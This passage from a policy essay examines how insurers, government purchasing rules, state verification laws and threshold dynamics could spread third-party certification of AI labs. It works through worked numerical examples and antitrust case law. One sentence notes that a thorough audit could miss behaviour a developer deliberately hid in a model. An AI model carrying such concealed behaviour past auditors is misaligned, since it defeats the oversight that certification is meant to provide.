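A lab that doesn't need insurance still sells to companies that do. A bank's insurer could ask which AI model the bank uses and charge more, or refuse cover, if the model's developer has no certificate. The bank would then have a reason to switch to a certified developer's model.

In the earlier example, the bank switched to a certified model that was nearly as good because switching cost $150,000 a year and saved an expected $190,000. Now suppose the bank insures the full $9.5 million it could lose in a failure. If the insurer charges $190,000 more for the uncertified model, the bank still switches. If it charges the same for both, the bank keeps the uncertified model, because the insurer bears the loss. Insurance that costs the same for either model therefore weakens the pressure on labs. An exclusion would put the loss back on the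 bank and restore its reason to prefer the safer model.

Insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little information about AI use. A customer's AI use may also be complicated. A bank might use one lab's model for customer service and another's for programming, and buy accounting software that contains a third. Any of these suppliers could switch models during the policy.

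Insurers still have a good reason to start asking customers which AI models they use. To limit correlated losses, they need to know how many customers depend on the same model. Once the application form asks about the model, adding a question about whether its developer is certified would take little extra effort.

Insurers would find it harder to decide which certificate to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 lets developers set their own limits on risk, and AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. If a bank's insurer asked for AIUC-1, the company that built the bank's agent could get certified even if the lab that built the underlying model had never let an auditor in. Thousands of companies could have certified agents running on models from uncertified labs. To reach the labs, insurers would have to ask for something closer to the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

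Insurers may also struggle to judge a lab's most powerful models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because labs restrict access and public tests have become too easy. An outside audit would therefore be more useful to insurers for these models than for an ordinary chatbot, which they could test themselves.

### Will the market supply cover without help?

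Abraham and Sharkey think worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They also recommend considering each kind of loss separately, since some may be insurable even if others are not. For example, cover for copyright claims could be scarce even if insurers are willing to pay when a warehouse robot injures someone.

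The new exclusions weaken the first part of this argument, but how much depends on how many insurers use them. A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that silent cover still accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Silent cover can also turn out not to apply when a customer makes a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

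CSIS accepts that the new policies from CFC, Coalition and AIUC give the optimists some support, although their coverage limits are small. But it argues that AI is spreading too quickly for the market to take 20 years to mature, as cyber insurance did. It recommends incident reporting, common exclusion wording and licensed verifiers to help the market develop faster, and a government backstop for catastrophic losses in case the market fails. It says that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would never be used and would cost nothing.

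That last claim is too strong. CSIS itself cites evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance created moral hazard. Insurers that expect government help could become less careful, even if they never receive it. The case for better incident data is much stronger, because insurers need that data whether the market grows quickly or slowly.

Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the supply of cover, certification may not become more common. AI insurers could rely on questionnaires, as cyber insurers mostly did. They would have a better reason to insist on an audit if they could trace a large claim to an untested model.

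## What can governments do through purchasing and legal rewards, short of a mandate?

A government can push companies towards certification without requiring it of everyone. It can refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, but this affects only companies that want its business. A supplier that sells loan software to banks can ignore the rule unless the banks adopt the same one. A government can also give certified companies an advantage in court, which matters only to companies that expect lawsuits.

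### Cyber Essentials

Britain uses this approach with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protection against common internet attacks. The government launched it in June 2014 and made it a condition of central government contracts that involve handling personal information or supplying certain IT products and services.

An applicant answers questions about five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software, and security updates. Its board signs off the answers and an assessor reviews them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the applicant's systems. Both certificates last a year.

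Certifiers issued 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, according to *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of official data by the security company CyberSmart. The government's total of 61,430 is larger because it counts organisations certified at the higher level twice. The 46,245 certificates would cover about 3.3% of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, or under 1% of all 5.5 million businesses.

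| Employees | Share certified, year to June 2024 | Share certified, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40% | 52% |
| 50–249 | 18% | 24% |
| 10–49 | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1–9 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The true shares are probably lower, especially for large companies, because one organisation can hold several certificates, and some certificates belong to public bodies and charities, which are not included in the count of businesses.

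The purchasing rule led companies to get certified. The technology department (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 606 current and former certificate holders for its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). When asked for the main reason they first got certified, 35% chose a contract requirement, 17% a customer requirement, and only 16% improving their security. The evaluation's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the answer option didn't specify whose contract.

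Applicants' stated reasons suggest that the government now matters less. In the year to June 2026, about 11% of applications cited a government contract and 12% a commercial one. Another 40% cited giving customers confidence, which could range from responding to a customer's hint to pursuing a marketing idea. Only 2% cited insurers, even though a certificate can come with cyber insurance. These figures include renewals, so they don't contradict the survey, which asked about first certificates.

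### Why most businesses stayed out

Most small businesses never bid for the contracts that require Cyber Essentials, so any requirement to get certified would have to come from another customer. Only 15% of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey required it of their own suppliers and planned to continue, while 51% neither required it nor were considering doing so. Although 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, an uncertified one can still win the work by offering a lower price.

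In a separate survey of 516 organisations that had never held the certificate, 92% were confident that they could withstand a common, unsophisticated attack. Yet 72% used no other security scheme or standard, so many of the confident organisations had no outside evidence that they could.

Cost discourages some of the rest. Certificate holders complained most about paying for the changes they had to make, and several found that renewal got harder each year. Large organisations with old equipment struggled to apply the controls across their networks. The owner or manager of one very small business told the evaluators that the government's approach of "asking nicely" was not working.

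Companies that join tend to stay. CyberSmart estimates they renew 85% to 90% of certificates. A purchasing rule can therefore create a lasting group of certified companies and still leave out most of the economy.

### Do certified companies have fewer incidents?

The most impressive figures come from insurance. The evaluation cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) gave Parliament a more recent figure of 92%.

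However, careful companies may be more likely to get certified in the first place. Suppose careful companies make 2 claims per 1,000 policies, careless ones make 25, and certification has no effect on either. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones got certified, certified companies would still make 92% fewer claims per policy than uncertified ones.

Real companies won't divide that neatly, but there is evidence of a difference. DSIT reports that 66% of businesses using Cyber Essentials had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 18% of other businesses. Certificate holders thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. The controls probably work, since updating software closes known security holes. But we can't tell from the insurance figures how much of the difference is due to the certificate, and Narayan said the government has no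 data on whether certified organisations reported incidents.

The evidence on suppliers is even weaker. The government said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that organisations requiring the certificate have fewer incidents involving third parties. But in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

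### FedRAMP

The United States has a stricter scheme for cloud services, which run on the provider's computers and are used over the internet. Since 2011, federal agencies have been supposed to use services authorised under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An outside assessor usually tests the service against a long list of security controls, and a government official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment.

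FedRAMP examines suppliers much more thoroughly than basic Cyber Essentials, but it costs far more. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported cost estimates for an authorisation ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The traditional process could take more than a year, partly because a supplier usually had to find an agency to sponsor it. A startup could run out of money before its first federal sale. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and doesn't need a sponsor.

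Agencies haven't always followed the rule. The same office found in 2019 that 15 of 24 agencies sometimes used cloud services without going through FedRAMP. A purchasing rule has less force if a supplier expects officials to make an exception for a product they want, as they might for a frontier model.

Private companies can look up authorised services on a public list, but many suppliers sell the government a separate version of their product. A bank that buys the commercial version can't assume the assessor tested it. AI labs could likewise get only a government version of a model certified and leave the public version unchanged.

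### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal rules on buying AI mostly concern contract terms and documents. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them to prevent suppliers from training public AI models on non-public government data without consent. It also told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. In December 2025 it told agencies buying large language models to ask for documents such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model.

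Neither memo requires ISO/IEC 42001 or any other AI certificate. A cloud-based AI service may need FedRAMP authorisation, which covers the service's security but not the accuracy of the model's answers. California requires bidders to disclose whether their product includes generative AI and to describe it on a state form, but it doesn't require a certificate.

Many local governments use a similar form, the AI FactSheet, from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies. It contains 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's data, testing and intended use. Suppliers usually have to complete one to join the coalition or sell to its members, but the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate.

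In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed factsheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Governments wanted to use the factsheets to check suppliers and assess risks, but suppliers often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that a government would need to make a decision.

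Suppliers had reason to be vague, since they worried about lawsuits, competitors and how readers would interpret their answers, and gained little by saying more. Requiring a factsheet doesn't change this, because a vague answer meets the requirement as well as a detailed one. Kuehnert and colleagues still think factsheets are useful for starting a conversation, provided that governments follow them with tests or outside evaluations.

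The suppliers interviewed for the study had at most 200 employees, so it doesn't show how a frontier lab would answer. A lab would have more staff to fill in the form but also more to lose from disclosing a weakness.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits and buy frontier AI only from companies with insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The insurance condition could indirectly create demand for certificates if insurers required them. But a government would have to decide how much cover is enough. If it accepted $50 million, a frontier lab could meet the requirement without insuring most of what a serious accident might cost.

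### When purchasing rules serve political ends

The December 2025 memo carried out an order by President Trump, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Safety wasn't the memo's main subject. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as neutral on subjects like race and gender, so this administration, or a later one with opposite views, could use the rule to punish a lab for answers it dislikes.

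A purchasing rule could also exclude models because of the country they come from. If an agency refused to buy anything built on a Chinese model, a certificate wouldn't help a supplier that used one, however well the model had performed in tests.

The agency might have a good security reason for such a rule, since even a thorough audit could miss behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden in a model. But the rule would also protect American labs from cheap competitors, and it would give a Chinese developer no reason to make its models safer, because no improvement would end its exclusion.

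A government could limit political influence by relying on a standard written by an independent body. But the government would still choose which standard to accept, and that choice could change after an election. Companies may hesitate to spend millions of dollars on a certificate that the next administration might ignore.

### Legal rewards for verified companies

Several American states have considered rewarding companies that let government-approved private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), check their AI systems. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball developed versions of the idea, and Fathom turned Ball's into model legislation. Fathom sponsored California's bill and testified for Ohio's. It also told California legislators that it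 was one of the few organisations qualified to do the checks.

| | Connecticut | Ohio, House Bill 628 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030 | Bill; still in a House committee in May 2026 | Law; criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
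| What a check does in an injury lawsuit | The company can use it as evidence | The court presumes that the company isn't liable | The audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case |

Connecticut's pilot is part of a broad AI law enacted in May 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each would-be verifier proposes the risks it will check, the acceptable level of each, and how to measure them. The department signs an agreement with each verifier it approves. The verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a major change, such as new training data or a new use.

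A company can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not in state enforcement cases, and the lawsuit must concern a risk the verifier checked. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

Ohio's bill would give companies much more legal protection. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a victim could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim would have to prove that the company did something on the bill's list, such as acting recklessly or hiding a known risk from the verifier, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list, so a company that followed the verifier's rules but carelessly missed an obvious danger could avoid paying.

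According to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of a March hearing, Fathom's witness expected schools and health-care purchasers to prefer verified suppliers. At another hearing, according to the same site's summary, a witness from the American Consumer Institute supported the voluntary approach but warned legislators not to let it become mandatory in practice. That could happen if enough schools and hospitals required verification rather than just preferring it.

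The first version of California's SB 813 offered certified companies an even stronger reward, a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A later version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care, while letting victims try to prove otherwise. The Institute for Law and AI reports that the bill failed, but the governor signed a version without either protection on 9 September 2026.

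The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". No company has to hire a verifier. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

### How a legal reward changes a company's decision

A safe harbour is legal protection for companies that meet a stated condition, such as holding a certificate. Ohio's presumption comes close to one, whereas the Connecticut and California laws only give a company something to show the court. If lawsuits are a company's only reason for getting verified, it should do so when:

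n × L × (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) > c

Here n is the number of relevant lawsuits it expects each year, and L is the average amount it pays if it loses. p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are its chances of losing without and with verification, and c is the yearly cost of verification.

Suppose a large lab expects four injury lawsuits a year, each worth $2 million, and would lose half of them. If evidence of verification cuts its chance of losing to 45%, the lab saves $400,000 a year. If a legal presumption in its favor cuts that chance to 10%, the lab saves $3.2 million. If verification costs $500,000 a year, the lab would pay for it to get the presumption, but not if it served only as evidence.

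A startup that expects one such lawsuit every 20 years would save only $5,000 a year from the evidence and $40,000 from the presumption. Legal rewards should therefore appeal most to the large labs, which customers and insurers find hard to influence. But each state's reward applies only to cases heard in its courts or decided under its law. Connecticut has about 1% of the US population, so even a strong reward there would help a lab little. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects Ohio's presumption to affect very few cases in the near term.

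### What victims could lose

In this example, the lab's $3.2 million saving comes entirely from victims. Four people who each lose $2 million would together recover $4 million on average without the presumption and $800,000 with it. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the original bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objects that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause. California's Chamber of Commerce and consumer attorneys, who are usually on opposite sides, both opposed the bill.

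Victims could still benefit if verification prevented enough injuries. Without the presumption, the four victims are left with $4 million of uncompensated losses in total. With it, each victim is left with $1.8 million, so verification would have to prevent around 44% of injuries, reducing them from 4 to about 2.2, to make up for the lost compensation.

A strong legal reward can also make a company less careful about anything its verifier doesn't check. Suppose the lab could prevent one injury a year by spending $600,000 on a safeguard. If the lab loses half its cases, the safeguard saves it $1 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. If the legal reward means the lab loses only 10% of its cases, the safeguard saves it $200,000, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it unless the verifier insists.

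The case for a safe harbour therefore depends on the verifier making developers at least as careful as the threat of lawsuits would. That is hard to guarantee when the developer chooses and pays the verifier. A quick check of documents wouldn't be enough, and even the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues propose as a starting point could miss dangers that take skill to find.

Under Ohio's bill, the Attorney General would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, although the verifier might first get a chance to fix the problem. This would give verifiers a strong incentive to be careful. But if the state applied the rule strictly, a good verifier of a model with millions of users could lose its licence after one accident, and few organisations might want the job.

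Connecticut avoids most of this danger because victims keep their right to sue for ordinary carelessness, and the company gains only a piece of evidence. But the reward may be too weak to attract many companies. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and the evaluators may consider, among other things, how many companies took part.

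## How much participation is enough for the rest to follow?

How much participation is enough depends on the market. A lab gains from a certificate only if it would lose more profit without one than the certificate costs, and some labs have much more to lose than others. Buyers are also more willing to refuse uncertified labs when they can choose among good certified ones. Critical mass is the smallest commitment by gatekeepers or labs that makes joining worthwhile for the others, and it can differ greatly between two markets that look almost the same.

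### Thresholds

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this way of thinking in the 1970s, partly to explain why the racial make-up of a neighbourhood can change suddenly. As Heal and Kunreuther (2010) describe his example, white residents start to leave once the share of non-white residents reaches a critical level, and each departure encourages others. He also applied the idea to jaywalking, applause and pick-up volleyball games. His main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that the same group can have more than one stable outcome.

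Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a general model from Schelling's idea. A person's threshold is the share of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One will riot even if nobody else does, another will riot once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last person, who will riot once 99 have. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

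If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In symbols, the model is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when r no longer changes.

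The average threshold is a poor guide to how many people will join. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all do if it is slightly larger. Chance matters too. When Granovetter draws crowds of 100 at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than half of the crowds produce one rioter or none. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, so one unusually reluctant company could make just as much difference.

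### A market with five labs

A lab's joining threshold is the share of customer spending that must refuse uncertified labs before certification pays:

joining threshold = c / π

Here c is the yearly cost of certification, and π is the lab's yearly profit from customers who might refuse to buy from an uncertified lab. If certification costs $9 million a year and the lab makes $60 million a year in profit from business customers, its threshold is 15%. It should join once buyers responsible for more than 15% of business spending refuse uncertified labs, assuming its own customers are typical.

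Suppose five labs face that $9 million cost. Even when no lab is certified, buyers who account for 10% of spending refuse to buy from uncertified labs, perhaps by using no frontier model. That share rises to 20% when one lab is certified, 35% with two, 50% with three and 60% with four.

| Lab | Yearly profit from business customers | Joining threshold | Spending that refuses when the lab decides | Does it join? |
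|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 million | 5% | 10% | Yes |
| B | $60 million | 15% | 20% | Yes |
| C | $30 million | 30% | 35% | Yes |
| D | $20 million | 45% | 50% | Yes |
| E | $10 million | 90% | 60% | No |

Four of the five labs get certified, although buyers responsible for only 10% of spending insisted on it at the start. Lab E, which might sell mostly to individual subscribers, stays out. The certificate is now de facto mandatory by the test that half the market is closed to a lab without it, even though Lab E can do without it.

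Now suppose lab B earns $36 million from business customers instead of $60 million, which raises its threshold to 25%. Lab A still joins, but refusals reach only 20%, so B doesn't join. Labs C and D have even higher thresholds, so the process stops with one certified lab.

If buyers with another 6% of spending pledged to refuse uncertified labs, labs would start joining again. Refusals would reach 26% of spending, enough for B to join. With two labs certified, refusals would rise to at least 35%, which is enough for C, and then D would follow. The buyers could soon drop their pledge, because B would have reason to stay certified without it. But a pledge covering only another 4% would bring refusals to 24%, too little for B to join, and its organisers might wrongly conclude that pledges don't work.

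As in Schelling's models, this market has two stable outcomes, one certified lab or four. The number of certificates doesn't show how close the market is to moving from one to the other. An observer who saw only lab A's certificate might think the other labs weren't interested, even though six points of spending would bring in three of them.

Experimental evidence supports this kind of model. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members weighed the benefit of abandoning a norm against the cost of not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted what happened in 96% of the groups. Predictions about AI labs would be much less accurate, because outsiders don't know what each lab would lose or which buyers would really refuse.

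### Why labs and buyers wait for each other

Banks and AI labs can each sensibly wait for the other to act first, even if both would prefer a market in which certification was normal. A bank that refuses to buy from uncertified labs before any good lab is certified has to use a weaker model. A lab that gets certified before many banks insist on it pays for a certificate that brings in little business.

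Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied a similar problem with products that are more useful when other people use compatible ones. If users have to switch to a new standard gradually, the first to switch bear more than their share of the drawbacks of temporary incompatibility. This can lead to "excess inertia", in which people stay with the old standard even though they would all gain from switching together.

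Early certification can be costly in the same way. Suppose two labs would each gain $5 million if both got certified, because more hospitals and banks would be willing to buy AI. The first to get certified pays $6 million because its auditors are still working out how to test a frontier model, and the second pays $2 million. Together they would gain $10 million and pay $8 million. But the first would lose $1 million, so each waits for the other to start. If they split the cost equally, each would net $1 million. A certifier could also solve the problem by giving the first applicant a discount.

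Farrell and Saloner add that temporary price cuts can permanently keep a new product out of a market. Lab B could use a similar tactic against the six-point pledge by offering a one-year discount to a buyer responsible for two of those points. If the buyer accepted, refusals would fall to 24% and B could put off certification. The other buyers might give up before the discount ended.

A market can also switch to a new standard too quickly, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". This can happen because a switch leaves users of the old standard stranded. If buyers suddenly switched from ISO/IEC 42001 to a stricter certificate, suppliers that had just paid for the old one would have to pay again, even if buyers gained little.

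Customers may prolong the waiting by punishing anyone who acts differently. In experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, participants who could set the penalty for nonconformity set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A bank could do the same by blaming a purchasing officer for choosing a certified lab that nobody else used yet. If the bank wants its staff to help change the market, it should tell them in advance that it won't blame them for such a choice.

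### The smallest group that can tip the rest

Anyone starting the process has to decide whom to persuade first. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, looked for the smallest group whose decision to invest in safety would make it worthwhile for everyone else to invest. They call this group the "minimum critical coalition". Their work began with airline security, where an airline gains more from its own precautions when other airlines take them too.

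In an example from their 2010 paper, each of ten players can stay put or switch. Player 1 gets 0.91 for staying put, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. A player who switches gets 1 for each other player who has switched, so nobody gains by going first.

If player 10 switches anyway, player 1 can earn 1 by switching instead of 0.91 by staying, so it follows. Player 2 can then earn 2 instead of 1.82, and the rest join in turn. No other player can bring in all the rest alone. If player 5 went first, players 1 to 4 would follow, but player 6 would not, because it would earn 5 by switching and 5.46 by staying. But player 10 has the least reason to help, because it earns 9.1 by staying and can't earn more than 9 by switching. Someone else would have to pay it to switch or compel it to.

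The five-lab market works in a similar way when it is stuck at one certificate. Lab A gets certified anyway, so persuading it achieves nothing. If somebody paid lab E to get certified, there would be two certified labs and refusals would reach 35%. That would bring in B, then C and D, until all five were certified. E would need about $7 million in the first year, because certification would cost it $9 million and prevent only $2 million of lost profit. Once the others had joined, E would still need about $3 million a year.

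Lab B would be cheaper to persuade. At 20% refusals, a certificate saves it $7.2 million and costs $9 million, so a single payment of just over $1.8 million would be enough to persuade it. C and D would then follow, and B would no longer need a subsidy. A funder has to decide whether getting E as well is worth the extra money.

In these examples every certified lab has the same effect on buyers. Real labs differ, so which labs join matters more than how many do. Heal and Kunreuther show that when each player affects all the others equally, and those effects add up, the smallest tipping group consists of the players with the largest effects. If most banks want one particular model, a certificate for its developer might raise refusals by 30 points, because those banks could then refuse uncertified labs and still use the model they want. Certificates for three minor labs might raise refusals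 by only five points in total.

The same is true of buyers. The missing 6% of spending could come from one very large bank or from 60 companies with 0.1% each, and the bank would be much easier to recruit. Some buyers are also influenced more by their peers than by strangers. In an example from Granovetter, 48 of 100 people in a crowd are rioting, and one person will join once half the crowd has. Suppose this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice. The count is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. A hospital might similarly follow a few respected hospitals long before most of the market has acted.

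### Why the 25% finding doesn't apply

People sometimes cite 25% as the share of a group needed to change everyone else's behaviour. The figure comes from an experiment in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Both earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't.

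Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to keep using a different one. In the five groups where this minority was smaller than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

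This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal. Their model gives a lower figure when people remember fewer past rounds, and they mention earlier estimates from 10% to 40%.

The market for AI certificates also differs from the experiment in several ways:

- Typing a different name costs nothing in itself, while a lab could pay millions of dollars a year to be certified.
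- The participants had equal power, but one AI buyer may spend a thousand times as much as another.
- The committed minority never gave up. A bank might abandon its refusal when a better uncertified model came out.
- Participants learned only from their partners' choices, whereas a lab can read a large customer's purchasing policy and respond before losing a sale.

The five-lab examples show that the figure can be far from 25%. In the first example, refusals by buyers who account for 10% of spending were enough to get four labs certified. If the most willing lab's threshold were 40% instead, refusals by buyers who account for 25% of spending wouldn't persuade any lab.

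### What a stricter standard does

A stricter standard usually costs more to meet, so it raises every lab's joining threshold. If buyers behave as they did in the first five-lab example, changing the yearly cost has a large effect:

| Yearly cost of certification | Joining thresholds of labs A to E | Labs that join |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3%, 8%, 17%, 25%, 50% | 5 |
| $9 million | 5%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 90% | 4 |
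| $13.5 million | 7.5%, 22.5%, 45%, 67.5%, 135% | 1 |

A threshold of 135% means that lab E would lose money on certification even if every business customer refused to buy from uncertified labs.

Raising the cost by half reduces the number of certified labs from four to one, but only if buyers value both certificates equally. Buyers might refuse uncertified labs more often if the stricter certificate were better evidence of safety. Suppose refusals started at 15% and rose to 30%, 50% and 65% as the first three labs joined. A, B and C would then get certified even at $13.5 million, and D would just miss its threshold of 67.5%.

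A strict standard that few labs meet can also prevent more harm than an easy one that many meet. Suppose each lab has a 4% yearly chance of a serious accident, which an easy standard reduces to 3.5% and a strict one to 2%. If four labs meet the easy standard, the expected number of accidents falls by 0.02 a year. It falls by the same amount if one lab meets the strict standard, and by 0.06 if three do. Participation alone is therefore a bad measure of success, and the right choice depends on how much safety each requirement adds and how many labs it drives away.

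Attracting labs with an easy standard and tightening it later could fail if buyers adjust quickly. In the first example, suppose the tighter standard raises the cost from $9 million to $13.5 million after four labs have joined. D drops out because its threshold is now 67.5%. With fewer good certified labs to choose from, some buyers stop refusing uncertified labs, so C leaves and then B. Granovetter calls a similar process a "reverse bandwagon".

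If buyers have already written the certificate into their purchasing rules, refusals might stay at 60%. D would still leave, but A, B and C would stay. Three labs would then meet the strict standard after starting with an easy one, compared with only one lab if the certifier had started with the strict standard. A certifier should therefore wait until buyers' rules are firmly in place before making the standard much harder.

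### Can gatekeepers agree to refuse together?

Buyers could avoid waiting for each other by agreeing to stop buying from uncertified labs on the same date. In the United States, such an agreement could break competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it can apply even when the participants say they are promoting safety.

The closest case is *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), in which a manufacturer of gas burners sued the American Gas Association and ten of its members over a safety seal. The association tested burners and put its seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal. It claimed that the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and that the tests weren't objective because its competitors influenced them. It also said that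 gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so nobody would buy its product.

The lower courts dismissed the case, partly because the company hadn't shown that the public was worse off. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the case proceed. Customers wouldn't buy even a good burner if they couldn't get gas for it, and the law forbids conspiring to shut a product out this way. At that stage the court had to assume that the company's claims were true, so it didn't decide whether the tests were unfair.

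A similar dispute could arise in AI if leading labs helped to write a standard and cloud companies then agreed not to rent computing power to any lab that failed it. An independent certifier with objective tests would address one of Radiant Burners' complaints, but not the complaint that companies had agreed to refuse supply. The ruling concerns companies acting together, so a bank that decides by itself to buy only from certified labs is in a much safer position. The ruling also doesn't prohibit testing products, awarding a seal or publishing the results.

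Insurers have more freedom to act together. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts the "business of insurance" from federal competition law where states regulate it, but it does not exempt boycotts, coercion or intimidation. According to the Government Accountability Office (2005), the exemption covers only activities directly tied to core insurance functions, such as setting rates, or to the relationship between insurers and their customers.

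The Supreme Court considered what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to change the standard American liability policy so that it would cover only claims made during the policy period, exclude sudden pollution, and count legal costs towards the policy's limit. To force these changes, reinsurers allegedly refused to reinsure policies written on the old terms.

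The court held, five to four, that a boycott uses unrelated deals as leverage, so jointly refusing a deal until its own terms are acceptable isn't one. It gave the example of Captain Charles Boycott, the English land agent in Ireland for whom boycotts are named. If his tenants had only agreed not to renew their leases until he cut their rents, they would have been bargaining jointly over the leases. But they also refused to sell him food, which had nothing to do with the leases. The court still found enough allegations of real boycotts to let most of the claims proceed.

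In 1978, the Supreme Court had also let a case about a clearer boycott go ahead. Doctors in Rhode Island alleged that three malpractice insurers had refused to deal at all with a fourth insurer's customers, to make those customers accept the fourth insurer's new policy terms.

By this reasoning, insurers could probably agree to cover AI losses only when the model's developer is certified, because certification bears directly on the risk they are insuring. A court would have to accept that the condition is part of the business of insurance and that states regulate it. If insurers also refused to cover an uncertified lab's offices against fire until it got certified, that would look much more like a boycott, because the fire risk has little to do with the lab's models.

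Banks, hospitals and software companies don't have this exemption when they buy AI. The court noted in *Hartford Fire* that, outside insurance, joint agreements on contract terms are as unlawful as boycotts. It also allowed claims against reinsurers in London to proceed even though their conduct was legal in Britain, because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. American law may therefore reach foreign buyers or insurers that agree to refuse American labs.

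A pledge by each buyer to refuse uncertified labs if enough others do the same would best keep buyers from waiting for one another. It is also the hardest pledge to use legally, because it is an agreement among buyers and an excluded lab could sue for three times its losses. All three rulings are decades old, so a group considering such a pledge would need advice on how courts treat these agreements now.

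A safer approach is for one large buyer to announce its own rule and let others decide for themselves whether to copy it. Ford and General Motors announced their ISO 14001 requirements within hours of each other, but each set its own deadline and conditions. In the stalled five-lab market, a single bank with 6% of spending could restart certification without asking any other bank to join.

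## Which voluntary standards spread through a whole industry, and which stalled?

If joining thresholds work as described, a standard should spread when gatekeepers shut firms that lack it out of enough of the market, and stall when they only express a preference for it. Food safety, payment cards and forestry allow a rough test, because large companies promoted a private standard in each industry, with very different results.

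### Food safety

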